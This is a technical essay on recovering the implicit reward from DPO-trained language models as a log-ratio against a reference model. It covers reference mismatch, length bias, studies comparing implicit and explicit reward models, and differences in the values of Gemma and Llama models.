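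A substitute reference model from the same lineage causes a different kind of error. Many chat models are pretrained, then trained on example answers, then trained with DPO, and the proper reference is the checkpoint just before DPO. Using the pretrained model instead adds the log-ratio between that checkpoint and the pretrained model, so the score mixes what the model learned from the example answers with what it learned from the preferences. The mixed score might even help on some questions, but it's no longer the reward behind the preference data. Some methods for training on a log-ratio therefore use the teacher's own starting checkpoint as the reference.

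Something similar may explain the odd results for Qwen1.5 Chat. Lambert and colleagues note that its developers said only that they used DPO and didn't name the reference model. The instructions on Ecosyste.ms include an example that scores a small Qwen1.5 chat model against its pretrained base. The three Qwen models in the main comparison scored between 54% and 62% on Chat, and their scores rose by 25 to 36 points when Lambert and colleagues removed the reference model. The Chat scores of the other 11 models in that experiment all fell.

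The Qwen models may have been scored against the wrong reference, which would explain why removing it helped, but this is only a reasonable suspicion. Without the reference, the same models lost about 30 points on Chat Hard, so whatever reference was used helped there. The instructions also call for scoring two StableLM models against pretrained bases, and those models did well on Chat.

### Leaving the reference out

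When no reference is available, Zang and colleagues set π_ref to 1 for every answer, so the score is the answer's log-probability under the fine-tuned model. This equals the true log-ratio plus log π_ref, so it favors text that was already likely before fine-tuning.

In the example above, the plain log-probability still ranks the responses correctly, although with smaller gaps, because the rewards were large enough to overcome the reference model's preference for A. In general, the ranking stays correct if the reference model favours the worse answer by less than the log-ratio favours the better one, a condition that Yang and colleagues derived for DPO.

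Plain log-probability can fail to rank the responses correctly. If the reference had given A, B and C probabilities of 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02, training with the same rewards would have produced 0.711, 0.172 and 0.117. Plain log-probability would then rank the worst response, A, first and the best, C, last. The log-ratios would be −0.24, 0.76 and 1.76, still in the right order and exactly 1 apart.

In practice, reference models often rank the rejected answer above the chosen one. Yuan and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3 8B as references on UltraFeedback, and even the best did so in about 45% of pairs. They also report that after DPO, the orderings by log-ratio and by plain log-probability agree only about half the time, no more often than chance.

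Lambert and colleagues scored 14 DPO models with and without their reference models. Without the references, average accuracy over the four main sections fell by 4.5 to 18 points, to between 60% and 67%. Using no reference was still apparently better than using a wrong one. The table shows the changes for four of the models, in percentage points.

| Model | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
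|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral Instruct (8x7B) | −18.0 | −6.4 | −28.5 | −35.3 | −1.6 |
| Nous Hermes 2 DPO (Mistral 7B) | −15.6 | −6.1 | −21.2 | −48.7 | +13.7 |
| Zephyr beta (7B) | −10.9 | −9.2 | −16.6 | −18.3 | +0.5 |
| Qwen1.5 Chat (7B) | −4.5 | +35.8 | −29.9 | −27.9 | +3.9 |

Reasoning accuracy rose for 11 of the 14 models. Much of that section consists of pairs of code samples that differ by one or two tokens. Any model that knows the programming language gives a bug low probability, so the plain log-probability can be used to identify the buggy version without preference training. The wrong answers in Chat Hard are fluent but address a different question, so likelihood is a poor guide. The same explanation fits the large drops on Safety if the models gave harmful answers high probability before fine-tuning, though a preference for short answers may also have contributed.

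Leaving out the reference model is correct in one case, when the training method didn't use one. SimPO, for example, fits the preferences to the model's own probabilities, so a score without a reference matches how the model was trained.

### Length bias

The score is a sum over tokens, so small per-token tendencies add up. Lambert and colleagues point out that a plain log-probability penalises length, since every token's log-probability is negative. If tokens average −1, a 100-token answer scores −100 and a 400-token answer scores −400, a gap that hardly any difference in quality could make up for.

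Setting π_ref to 1 is therefore not neutral. If the reference instead assigned equal probability to each of 32,000 tokens, subtracting its log-probability would add about 10.4 per token, and the 400-token answer would win by a wide margin.

A proper reference removes most of this effect, because both models assign lower probability to long answers. The remaining bias can favor either short or long answers. Suppose the log-ratio averages −0.02 per token on some kind of text. Then a 100-token answer scores −2 and an equally good 400-token answer scores −8. If the average were +0.02, the longer answer would score 6 points higher instead. The average tends to be positive on text like the fine-tuned model's own and negative on text like the reference model's, so the direction of the bias depends on where the answers came from.

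Dividing each score by the answer's number of tokens makes the two answers in the case just described tie, as they should. But it also changes what the score means, because the DPO identity applies to the sum. If the answers differ in length, the offset log Z(x) no longer cancels after the division.

For instance, let β be 1 and let two answers have rewards of 3 and 4. Other possible answers have higher rewards, so log Z is 5 and the log-ratios are −2 and −1. If the first answer has 100 tokens and the second has 20, the averages are −0.02 and −0.05, so the worse answer scores higher. Dividing by length moves the scores of long answers closer to zero, which helps them if their log-ratio is negative and hurts them if it's positive. I would use the sum when the aim is to recover the trainer's reward, and compare answers of similar length where possible. If the aim is only to rank answers well,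 I would test both on pairs with known labels.

To limit this problem, Lambert and colleagues chose RewardBench pairs in which the better answer is about as long as the other or shorter, so a model can't succeed by favouring long answers. One part of the Chat section uses two sets of answers with the same average length. StableLM 2 12B and Mixtral got 100% there and Tülu 2 70B got 98.9%, so their log-ratios can identify the better answer without relying on length. The design gives an advantage to scores that favour short answers, including plain log-probabilities, which might do worse on pairs where the better answer is longer.

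The two DPO models in the audit by Zang and colleagues reacted very differently to length. The audit altered prompts and answers in ten ways and measured how much each model's confidence in the better answer fell, divided by the standard deviation of the changes. On chat questions, Tülu 2 13B's confidence did not fall significantly for any alteration. SOLAR's fell by 0.77 when the answers became longer and by 0.91 when they gained headings and lists, the largest falls of any model for those two changes. Omitting the reference model can make a score sensitive to length, so the SOLAR figures are hard to interpret without knowing the reference model. Confidence is a Bradley-Terry probability that changes with the scale of the reward, so it also depends on β, unlike the accuracy in RewardBench.

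### Obstacles to an exact comparison

Even with the right reference model, using the wrong chat template can distort the log-ratio. The template is the set of markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Both models have to score the same text with the template used in the DPO training, even if the reference model never saw that template before. The RewardBench instructions set a template by hand for several older models. A different template changes the probabilities, especially of the first few words, and the change may differ between a refusal and a helpful answer.

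A model's true reference normally has the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, but a substitute from another family often doesn't. We can still subtract the log-probabilities of the whole answer, but we can't match the two models' scores token by token. A similar problem arises when explicit reward models are used in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used only reward models with the same tokenizer as the model they were training, because supporting others is complicated.

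Lambert and colleagues ran their models with 16-bit numbers, as most people do, which introduces rounding errors. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If the raw token scores fall in that range and the rounding errors are independent, the log-ratio of a 500-token answer picks up an error of about 1. An error of that size can reverse the ranking of two answers with close scores, but is harmless when the scores are far apart. Quantisation, which stores the weights with even fewer bits, makes the errors larger, and they don't cancel between the two models because each has different weights to round. Scores from explicit reward models can also be unstable. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes a user who got varying results for one reward model from the benchmark's own tool.

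A deeper problem arises when developers average the weights of several fine-tuned models and publish only the merged model. If those models started from different checkpoints, no single reference model is correct. Even if they started from the same one, no training run produced the merged model, so its log-ratio blends several rewards in proportions that nobody chose directly.

The most common obstacle is that the reference model was never published. A developer may release the pretrained model and the final chat model but not the intermediate checkpoint that DPO started from. Lineage tests can help identify a model's family, but they can't recover the missing weights. Researchers can instead score against the pretrained model, which mixes the effects of supervised fine-tuning and DPO, or use the chat model's log-probabilities without a reference. Either method should be checked on labelled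 preference pairs before anyone relies on its scores.

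## Implicit and explicit reward models trained on the same data

The RewardBench scores can't show whether reading a reward from the log-ratio itself makes it less accurate, because the models differ in too many other ways. In two studies, researchers removed those differences by training an explicit and an implicit reward model from the same language model on the same preference pairs. They also knew the true reference model, because they had chosen it. The implicit rewards fitted the training pairs about as well as the explicit ones. They were usually worse at ranking answers from other sources or in unfamiliar wording, but better on code and some maths.

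### Six preference datasets

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) started from instruction-following versions of Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. They trained each reward model on one of three datasets: UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF (people's choices between answers from Anthropic's assistant) or Chatbot Arena (users' votes between two chatbots). They then tested it on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on five other datasets, including web-search answers and summaries.

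On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the implicit and explicit reward models performed about equally, with an average difference of less than a tenth of a percentage point over the nine combinations of model and dataset. On the other datasets, the explicit model had the higher average in all nine combinations, by 1.0 to 4.9 points.

Two further tests each changed one thing. In the first, the prompts still came from UltraFeedback, but a Llama 3 model wrote the answers. In the second, the reward models were trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. The implicit reward model did worse than the explicit one in both. Across all five settings, Lin and colleagues report an average accuracy loss of 3% and a maximum of 7%.

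Lin and colleagues conclude that the implicit reward "consistently underperforms", but their results include exceptions. For Gemma-2B, the implicit reward beat the explicit model in four of the 15 listed pairings of a training set with a different test set, by at most 1.3 points. It also won on RewardBench after training on Arena votes, with 60.1% against 56.3%, but lost by about 6 or 7 points after training on either of the other datasets.

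A few points of accuracy can matter a lot when a developer trains a model on the reward scores. Lin and colleagues had a Gemma-2B model write eight answers per prompt, used a reward model to pick the best and worst, and trained on those pairs with DPO. The model started with a length-corrected win rate of 10.1% against GPT-4. After two rounds, it reached 13.9% with the explicit reward and 11.1% with the implicit one, so the implicit reward produced just over a quarter of the explicit reward's gain.

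### Changed wording and changed subjects

In work that appeared in July 2025 and later at the ICLR 2026 conference, Razin, Lin and colleagues set out to explain the gap. They used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, and repeated each run with three random seeds. They trained both kinds of reward model on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs until the models ranked more than 99% of the pairs correctly.

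Razin and colleagues tested changes of wording separately from changes of subject. To change the wording, they had GPT-4.1 rewrite 200 held-out pairs with as few of the original words as possible, and translate them into French and Spanish. They read 40 of the paraphrases and found one that had changed the meaning. To change the subject, they used the maths and code pairs from RewardBench and maths pairs from RewardMATH. They then repeated the whole experiment with 1,000 RewardMATH pairs as the training data. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

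| Test pairs | Explicit, trained on chat | Implicit, trained on chat | Explicit, trained on maths | Implicit, trained on maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original wording | 75.2 | 64.6 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 48.5 | 46.2 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
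| RewardBench maths | 51.3 | 73.7 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardBench code | 75.4 | 83.0 | 60.4 | 74.0 |

Among the chat-trained models, the explicit reward model scored higher than the implicit one on the original and paraphrased answers for every language model and every seed, but it never scored higher on code. The maths-trained models scored below 50% on all the chat pairs, so we can't tell from those rows which kind judges better.

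The implicit models fail most clearly in the RewardBench maths row. After training on RewardMATH, the explicit models got 98.8% of these pairs right and the implicit ones 51.5%, about the same as guessing. The implicit models trained on chat scored 73.7% on the same pairs. Training on maths seems to have taught the implicit models something specific to how RewardMATH's solutions are written, which did not help on maths from another source.

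On ordinary held-out UltraFeedback pairs, Razin and colleagues found a gap of 10.6 points, while Lin and colleagues found a gap of 2.7 points for Gemma-2B and none for Mistral-7B. One likely reason is that Lin and colleagues trained on roughly 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs, which would cover far more of the words in the test answers than Razin and colleagues' 2,000 pairs. Neither study varied the amount of data, so this explanation is untested. Lin and colleagues also tuned the training settings separately for each kind of reward model. A published model whose developer ran DPO on the full UltraFeedback set is closer to Lin and colleagues' conditions, so its implicit reward may be less fragile than the table suggests.

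Razin and colleagues also compared the gap between two answers' rewards, divided by the standard deviation of all the rewards. The explicit models had the wider gap on every test set. The researchers had previously proved that when a reward varies little between answers, reinforcement learning on it is slow, so the difference could matter to anyone training on an implicit reward.

### How one training step affects other answers

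A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called its hidden representation. An output layer with one row of weights per token then converts that list into a score for each possible next token. An explicit reward model has one extra row of weights, which converts the representation of the finished answer into a reward.

Razin and colleagues worked out what one training step does to the reward of an answer that isn't in the training pair. Call the preferred answer y⁺, the rejected one y⁻ and the other answer y. They assumed that the representations, written h, stay fixed and that only the output weights change. For an explicit model, the change in the reward of y is proportional to

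h(y) · [ h(y⁺) − h(y⁻) ].

The reward for y goes up if its representation is more like the preferred answer's than the rejected one's. The particular words affect the reward only through the representation, which largely encodes meaning, so the reward for a paraphrase of the preferred answer goes up too.

For an implicit model, the change is a sum over pairs of tokens, with one token from y and the other from a training answer. Each pair contributes the similarity of the two tokens' contexts, multiplied by a coefficient ρ. The contribution counts as positive if the training token comes from y⁺ and negative if it comes from y⁻. The coefficient is

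ρ = (1 if the tokens are identical, otherwise 0) − p − q + s,

where p and q are the probabilities of each token in the other's context. The last term, s, measures how much the two next-token distributions overlap.

Suppose two contexts both give "yes" a probability of 0.4 and "certainly" 0.3, with the rest spread thinly over other tokens, so that s is about 0.25. If both tokens are "yes", ρ is 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.45. If one is "yes" and the other is "certainly", ρ is −0.3 − 0.4 + 0.25 = −0.45. So the term that rewards "yes" penalizes "certainly" about as strongly, even though they mean the same thing. This happens because the two words are alternatives for the same position, where the probabilities must sum to one.

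A smaller example shows the net effect on a ranking. Suppose a prompt has four one-word answers, each with a probability of 0.25 before training, and training raises the output score of "yes" by 1 and lowers that of "no" by 1. Suppose also that the explicit model represents each word by a single number for how strongly it expresses agreement, and that the weight on this number is 1 after training.

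| Answer | Representation | Explicit reward | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes (preferred in training) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.76 |
| sure | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.24 |
| nope | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.24 |
| no (rejected in training) | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.24 |

The explicit model gives "sure" a higher reward than "nope". The implicit model gives them the same reward, because training never changed the output weights of either word. Both words lost a little probability to "yes". Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-token answers with fixed representations, an implicit model's accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens stays at exactly 50%, however long it trains. An explicit model can rank such pairs correctly if the representations separate good answers from bad ones.

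Real training also changes the representations, and implicit reward models do learn something about meaning. The chat-trained ones scored 57.9% on paraphrases, which is poor but above chance.

A test with longer answers gave a more extreme result. Razin and colleagues trained four small models on 80 prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The preferred replies, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", agreed, and the rejected ones disagreed. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original replies perfectly. On paraphrases of those replies, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit ones were right about 2% of the time.

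At 2% accuracy, the implicit models almost always ranked the replies in the wrong order. Competition between similar words can cause this in longer answers, where the contexts differ and the effects no longer cancel. But the choice of replies probably contributed. Half of the disagreeing replies in training began with "My", and so did both of the agreeing paraphrases, so a model that had made "My" less likely as a first word would give those paraphrases a lower reward. That would still be relying on surface cues, and the explicit models handled the same coincidence. But the coincidence makes the 2% figure a poor guide to how often paraphrasing would reverse a ranking in ordinary text.

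The results on translated answers fit the theory less well. Implicit rewards lost only about 3 points of accuracy in French and Spanish, while the explicit models lost 9 to 11 and kept a smaller lead. We might expect the opposite if implicit rewards depend more on particular words, because translation changes all of them. The formula for ρ suggests a partial explanation. A French word is very unlikely in an English context, so it hardly competes with the English word that training rewarded, whereas an English synonym competes directly. That would make paraphrases harder than translations for an implicit reward, as the table shows. The formula doesn't explain why the explicit models lost so much accuracy on translations.

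Razin and colleagues ruled out two simpler causes in tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The pattern stayed the same when they trained implicit models without a reference model, and when they gave explicit models the average representation of all the tokens in an answer instead of only the last token's. They also tested a third kind of reward model across all six language models. This model is given an answer and asked whether it is correct, and the probability of "Yes" is the reward. It scored 71.4% on the original wording and 66.7% on paraphrases, much like an explicit model. The problem therefore comes from scoring an answer by the probabilities of its own tokens, not from using probabilities in general.

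Length is another surface cue that can distort an implicit reward. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports almost no relationship between length and implicit reward on the preference data used for training. But on answers the DPO models wrote themselves, length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward, so checking only the training data would not have revealed this relationship.

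### When sensitivity to single words helps

Razin and colleagues leave open why implicit rewards did better on code. One plausible reason is that a single wrong token can lower the log-ratio directly, while an explicit reward model has to retain information about the error in one summary of the whole answer.

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) report in *RM-Bench* that DPO models also did better than explicit reward models trained on the same preference data on a benchmark of subtle errors. A single language model wrote both the right and the wrong answers, so a reward model couldn't succeed by recognising a stronger model's style. In one example, the wrong answer replaces "superposition" with "entanglement" in a description of Schrödinger's cat. An explicit reward model scored the right answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47.

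This result is a counterexample to any general claim that implicit rewards are worse. It fits the token-based account, because the right and wrong answers share nearly all their words and the few that differ decide the comparison. But *RM-Bench* also includes pairs in which the wrong answer is longer or better formatted, so sensitivity to single errors may not fully explain the result.

A later benchmark, *RMGAP* (2026), found the opposite ranking. The implicit reward of an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model picked the better answer 55.4% of the time, while several explicit models of similar size scored between 62% and 70%. However, this comparison has the same weakness as the RewardBench one, because the models' developers used different training data.

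### Whether a judge has to learn to write

A rival explanation is that implicit reward models may do worse than explicit ones because they have a harder task. An implicit reward model is also a language model that writes answers, and checking a solution is often easier than finding one. DPO may therefore have to teach the model to write good answers, while an explicit reward model only has to learn to recognise them.

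*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, an ICML 2025 workshop paper, supports this view. It argues that generating good answers is harder than telling them apart from bad ones, and that fitting the DPO objective takes a larger model. It attributes much of the problem to the softmax, which turns a model's scores for all tokens into probabilities. The paper says this makes learning inefficient because vocabularies are large and most tokens are rare, and it proposes removing the softmax from the reward.

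Razin and colleagues prove that a model can rank answers correctly by log-ratio without learning to generate correct ones. Ranking every correct answer above every incorrect one requires only a fixed gap between their log-ratios. Suppose the reference model produces a correct answer once in a billion attempts, and the required gap is 5. Training can create that gap while making correct answers at most e⁵, or about 148, times more likely. The trained model would then rank the answers perfectly but still generate a correct one only about once in seven million attempts.

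The proof shows that such a model can exist, and an experiment by Razin and colleagues shows that ordinary training can produce one. They used a model with 1 billion parameters and graphs of ten points, some of them joined by lines. The task was to recognise a Hamiltonian cycle, a route along the lines that visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known method finds one quickly in every large graph. After training on 1,000 graphs, the implicit model ranked valid routes above invalid ones with an accuracy of 0.993 on new graphs, against 0.980 for the explicit model. When asked to find routes itself, the implicit model generated no valid ones for either the training or the test graphs.

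This is strong evidence that an implicit model can judge without learning to write, though the difficulty of writing may still matter sometimes. The task also suits a score built from tokens, because every invalid route contains a step between two unconnected points, where the score can fall. Judging an essay or a proof may not break down into individual steps as easily.

The workshop paper's point about model size can't explain the gap in the controlled studies, because both kinds of reward model fitted the training pairs in those studies. The point could apply to smaller models or larger datasets. Showing that writing good responses is harder than judging them also doesn't settle the disputed question of whether an implicit reward model has to write good responses to judge them well.

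The two accounts partly agree about the softmax. The negative terms in ρ exist because the softmax makes tokens compete for probability. Without it, and with fixed representations, ρ would be 1 for identical tokens and 0 for all others. In the four-word example, "sure" would no longer lose reward when training favoured "yes", but it would still tie with "nope" because training wouldn't change either word's weights. Removing the softmax might therefore prevent some reversals without teaching the model that two words mean the same thing. It also changes how the reward model is trained, so it can't repair someone else's existing checkpoint.

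Some of the disagreement goes away once we separate how well a model ranks answers from how well it writes them. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examines why RLHF tends to produce better models than DPO. It proves that under ideal conditions the two should produce the same model, provided the reward model and the language model can express the same rewards. Swamy and colleagues' preferred explanation for the difference in practice is that a model that judges answers well can often be simpler than one that writes them well. RLHF learns a simple reward model first, then looks only for language models that score well on it. Razin and colleagues accept that this may explain which method produces the model that writes better. But extracting a reward depends on how accurately the reward ranks answers, and they deny that the argument explains which reward does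 this better.

*Ultra-DPO* (2026) reports that as DPO moved a model further from its reference, the model's accuracy on held-out preference pairs kept rising, but its win rate against the reference rose and then fell. Someone choosing a checkpoint for its implicit reward might therefore want a later one than someone choosing it for its answers.

### Models trained by reinforcement learning

These results are about models trained on preference pairs through their own log-ratios. In reinforcement learning, a separate reward scores answers that the model has just written, and the log-ratio is a by-product. Neither Lin and colleagues nor Razin and colleagues trained a model with reinforcement learning and then tried to recover its reward, so their accuracy figures shouldn't be applied to models trained that way.

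There are two reasons to expect better results. If training with a KL penalty reached its exact optimum, two paraphrases with the same reward would have the same log-ratio. The run may also sample many wordings of a good answer, and an explicit reward model can score each by its meaning, so the log-ratio doesn't have to generalize from one wording to another that is just as good.

But reinforcement learning still updates a model by raising or lowering the log-probabilities of the answers it sampled, so the same coefficients determine how a step on one answer affects another. Raising the log-probability of one wording can lower that of a similar wording until the run samples the similar one too, which may never happen. If an answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the run samples its prompt 100 times, the answer has about a 1% chance of ever appearing. If it never appears, its log-ratio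 depends on what training did to other answers. Answers written by a different model could easily be among those the run never samples, and people often want to score those answers.

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) combines the two by training a model so that its log-ratio matches the scores of an explicit reward model. This gives the log-ratio a definite target, whereas plain DPO tends to push implicit rewards towards infinity. The reward is still a sum over tokens, though, so matching the scores on the training answers doesn't guarantee a match on paraphrases.

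A direct test would be to train a model by reinforcement learning against a known reward, then compare its log-ratio with that reward on answers and their paraphrases. For a published checkpoint whose reward is secret, a weaker test would be to have another model reword pairs of answers whose ranking is known, then check whether the log-ratio ranks the reworded answers the same way.

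## Log-ratios between Gemma and Llama models

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) deliberately computed a log-ratio between two models, neither of which was fine-tuned from the other. They calculated the reward that would turn Gemma 2 2B, Google's small model, into Llama 3.2 3B, Meta's small model. On the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", that reward favours "Freedom" and penalises "Love". Neither model was trained on this reward, but the difference it describes is real, because the pretrained models already show it and reward models built on the two families inherit it. Extracting a reward with a reference model from another family mixes differences like this into the result.

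### Why the question always has an answer

The identity that Rafailov and colleagues used holds for any reference model, so Gemma can serve as the reference for Llama, but other references work equally well. If the reference gives every response the same probability, the reward is Llama's log-probability. An earlier Llama checkpoint gives yet another reward. Each of these rewards would produce exactly the same Llama from its own reference, so the fact that a reward reproduces Llama is no evidence that anyone used it. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that, in its setting, one can recover a reward up to a constant by observing the behaviour it leads to in sufficiently different environments. A single pair of unrelated models doesn't provide those observations.

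The two models' training histories also rule out reading their log-ratio literally as a reward. *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's technical report, describes training the 2B model on 2 trillion tokens to match the token probabilities of a larger model. Google then fine-tuned it on example answers, applied RLHF and averaged several versions. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning a larger model and used the outputs of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as training targets, according to NVIDIA's *llama 3.2 3b for Nv IGI SDK*. The log-ratio between the finished models combines all their differences in data, design and fine-tuning.

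### Searching the whole vocabulary

The search method comes from *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, an earlier paper by several of the same researchers (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025). They gave explicit reward models the "greatest thing" prompt, tried every token in the vocabulary as the answer, and sorted the tokens by reward. This takes about 256,000 evaluations for a Gemma-based model and 128,000 for a Llama 3-based one. The search is certain to find the best and worst one-token answers.

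Of two reward models from the same developer, the one built on Gemma 2 2B gave top scores to variants of "love" and "wonder", while the one built on Llama 3.2 3B scored "freedom" highest.

The same search takes less compute with a log-ratio, because one pass through a language model gives the probabilities of all possible next tokens. However, the comparison can only include tokens that both models have, and Gemma and Llama share 85,517.

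A bigger problem is that most of these tokens are absurd answers to the prompt, such as fragments of code. Both models give them tiny probabilities, but one model's probability can be thousands of times larger than the other's, and the log-ratio depends only on that factor. Design choices can also affect the log-ratio. For example, Gemma 2 caps raw token scores at plus or minus 30, which limits how improbable a token can become.

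Christian and colleagues therefore weight each log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models. If p is the probability under the first model and q the probability under the second, the mixture-weighted log-ratio is

MWLR = ½ (p + q) · (log q − log p).

Here is an example with invented probabilities.

| Token | First model (p) | Second model (q) | Log-ratio | Mixture-weighted log-ratio |
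|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.61 | 0.483 |
| Love | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.10 | −0.439 |
| Wisdom | 0.001 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.013 |
| a stray code symbol | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁸ | 9.21 | 0.00000005 |

The code symbol has by far the highest unweighted log-ratio, although neither model is likely to write it. Weighting reduces its score to nearly zero and leaves "Freedom" and "Love" at opposite ends of the ranking.

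The weighted score is no longer the reward defined by the identity. A reward that turned the first model into the second would have to favour "Wisdom" over "Freedom", because the probability of "Wisdom" rose by a larger factor. The weighted score ranks "Freedom" higher because it makes more difference to what the models write. I would use the weighted score to look for differences between two models, and the plain log-ratio to score a given set of answers.

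To check the measure, Christian and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to answer the positive prompts with one of ten words such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", then compared it with the original model on nine held-out prompts. When the chat template matched the one used in training, the weighted log-ratio and three of the seven alternatives each put all ten words in their top ten. Without the matching template, weighting by q alone did as well as the mixture. They preferred the mixture because swapping the two models only flips the sign of each score. The test used a large, deliberate change and the true reference, so it doesn't show that scores between unrelated models reflect a trained reward.

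### Agency and communion

Christian and colleagues measured the difference between the families using a dictionary from psychology of agency and communion words. Agency words, such as "success" and "ability", concern individual goals, while communion words, such as "family" and "friendship", concern relationships. Ten leading explicit reward models, four built on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3, scored these words as answers to 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

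When prompted for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the models were prompted for the worst thing. This is good evidence that the scores reflect some kind of approval, because a model that only scored familiar words higher would do so in both cases.

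The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included more communion words than agency words for both groups of models. The Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

These ten models differ in more than their base. In the 2025 paper, Christian and colleagues found that the base model explained little of the similarity between reward models' token rankings after accounting for the models' RewardBench rankings. The language models themselves give more direct evidence of the split's origin. Christian and colleagues ranked 82 nouns by their log-probabilities under Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and found the same pattern, including the reversal, in both the instruction-tuned and pretrained versions. So the split must come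 from pretraining or from the larger models whose outputs these two learned to match.

The split between agency and communion also appeared in the weighted log-ratio, which doesn't require a list of value words. For the change from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, both instruction-tuned, the largest scores in either direction were −0.51 for the Markdown marker for bold text, 0.50 for "Freedom", −0.39 for "Love" and 0.29 for "That". Christian and colleagues suggest that agency and communion may be among the largest differences between the two models. They are on this prompt, but two of the top four tokens concern formatting and phrasing. A model trained on this reward would therefore learn to stop using bold text as well as to prefer freedom.

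Word fragments also make the log-ratios harder to interpret. The tokens that favour Llama include "Har", "Lib" and "Friend". These are probably the beginnings of "Harmony", "Liberty" and "Friendship", two of which are communion words. If Gemma's tokenizer encodes "Harmony" as one token and Llama's splits it into two, "Har" will appear to favour Llama even if both models choose the word equally often.

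The pattern held across model sizes. Christian and colleagues compared Gemma 2 models of 2 to 27 billion parameters with Llama 3 models of 1 to 70 billion, and "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairs. The gap generally grew with size, but this may be because larger models put more probability on their first choice, not because they have stronger values. If Llama gives "Freedom" a probability of 0.3, the weighted score is 0.38 when Gemma gives it 0.03 and 1.04 when Gemma gives it 0.0003, although Gemma would rarely write the word in either case.

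### How much preference data removes the split

Christian and colleagues also trained explicit reward models from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, with identical data and settings. On about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork preference dataset, the gap between the two narrowed early in training, stabilised about a third of the way through and never closed.

They then trained on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a second dataset. More data reduced the gap, but it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate it. The choice of dataset made little difference.

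That figure isn't a general threshold. Reward models built on Qwen 2.5 3B favoured communion words even more than the Gemma-based ones did, and they still differed from the other two families at the largest data size. Two public reward models, one built on Gemma and one on Llama, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers used a training method that preserves the base model's ability to generate text and may also preserve its preferences.

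In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, using either DPO or PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. They asked the models what a person would say about, for instance, a friend's bad cake, and estimated how much weight the answers gave to being informative and to being kind. Both models gave more weight to being informative after training on UltraFeedback than after training on HH-RLHF. But Qwen gave it more weight than Llama with either dataset, and this difference mostly persisted through training.

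### What this means for extraction

The results of Murthy and colleagues show why the choice of reference matters. The preference data shifted both models in similar directions, but the base models already differed before training. Comparing each trained model with its own starting checkpoint isolates that shift. Comparing a trained Llama with Qwen would mix the shift with the existing difference between the base models.

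Mixing Gemma and Llama models can reverse the extracted preference, as in the earlier examples of reference mismatch. Suppose a Llama model gives "Freedom" a probability of 0.4 and "Love" 0.2. A trainer rewards "Love" by 0.69 more than "Freedom", with β at 1, which makes the two equally likely. The log-ratio against the original Llama model recovers the 0.69 gap in favour of "Love". If the reference is instead a Gemma model that gives "Freedom" 0.1 and "Love" 0.6, the log-ratio favours "Freedom" by 1.79. Training another model on this extracted reward would push it towards "Freedom", even though the original fine-tuning rewarded "Love" more.

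Using the true reference doesn't remove every preference that comes from pretraining. If the trainer scored answers with a Gemma-based reward model, any bias that model had towards communion words was part of the reward, and a faithful extraction will recover it. The published checkpoints may not reveal that the bias came from the model the reward model was built on.

In DPO, the log-ratio is zero for every response when training begins, so the score starts with no inherited preference. The base model could still influence the score later, because its representations affect how training on one answer changes the scores of others. Christian and colleagues trained only explicit reward models, so we don't know whether DPO log-ratios against the true reference would show the agency and communion split.

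For ordinary answers, a model's log-probability relative to other models correlates only weakly with the scores of explicit reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) computed the log-probability of 4,800 answers under ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They divided by each answer's length in bytes to compare models with different tokenizers. For each model, they subtracted the median of the other nine and correlated the result with the scores of five explicit reward models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, although some individual models reached 0.2 to 0.4.

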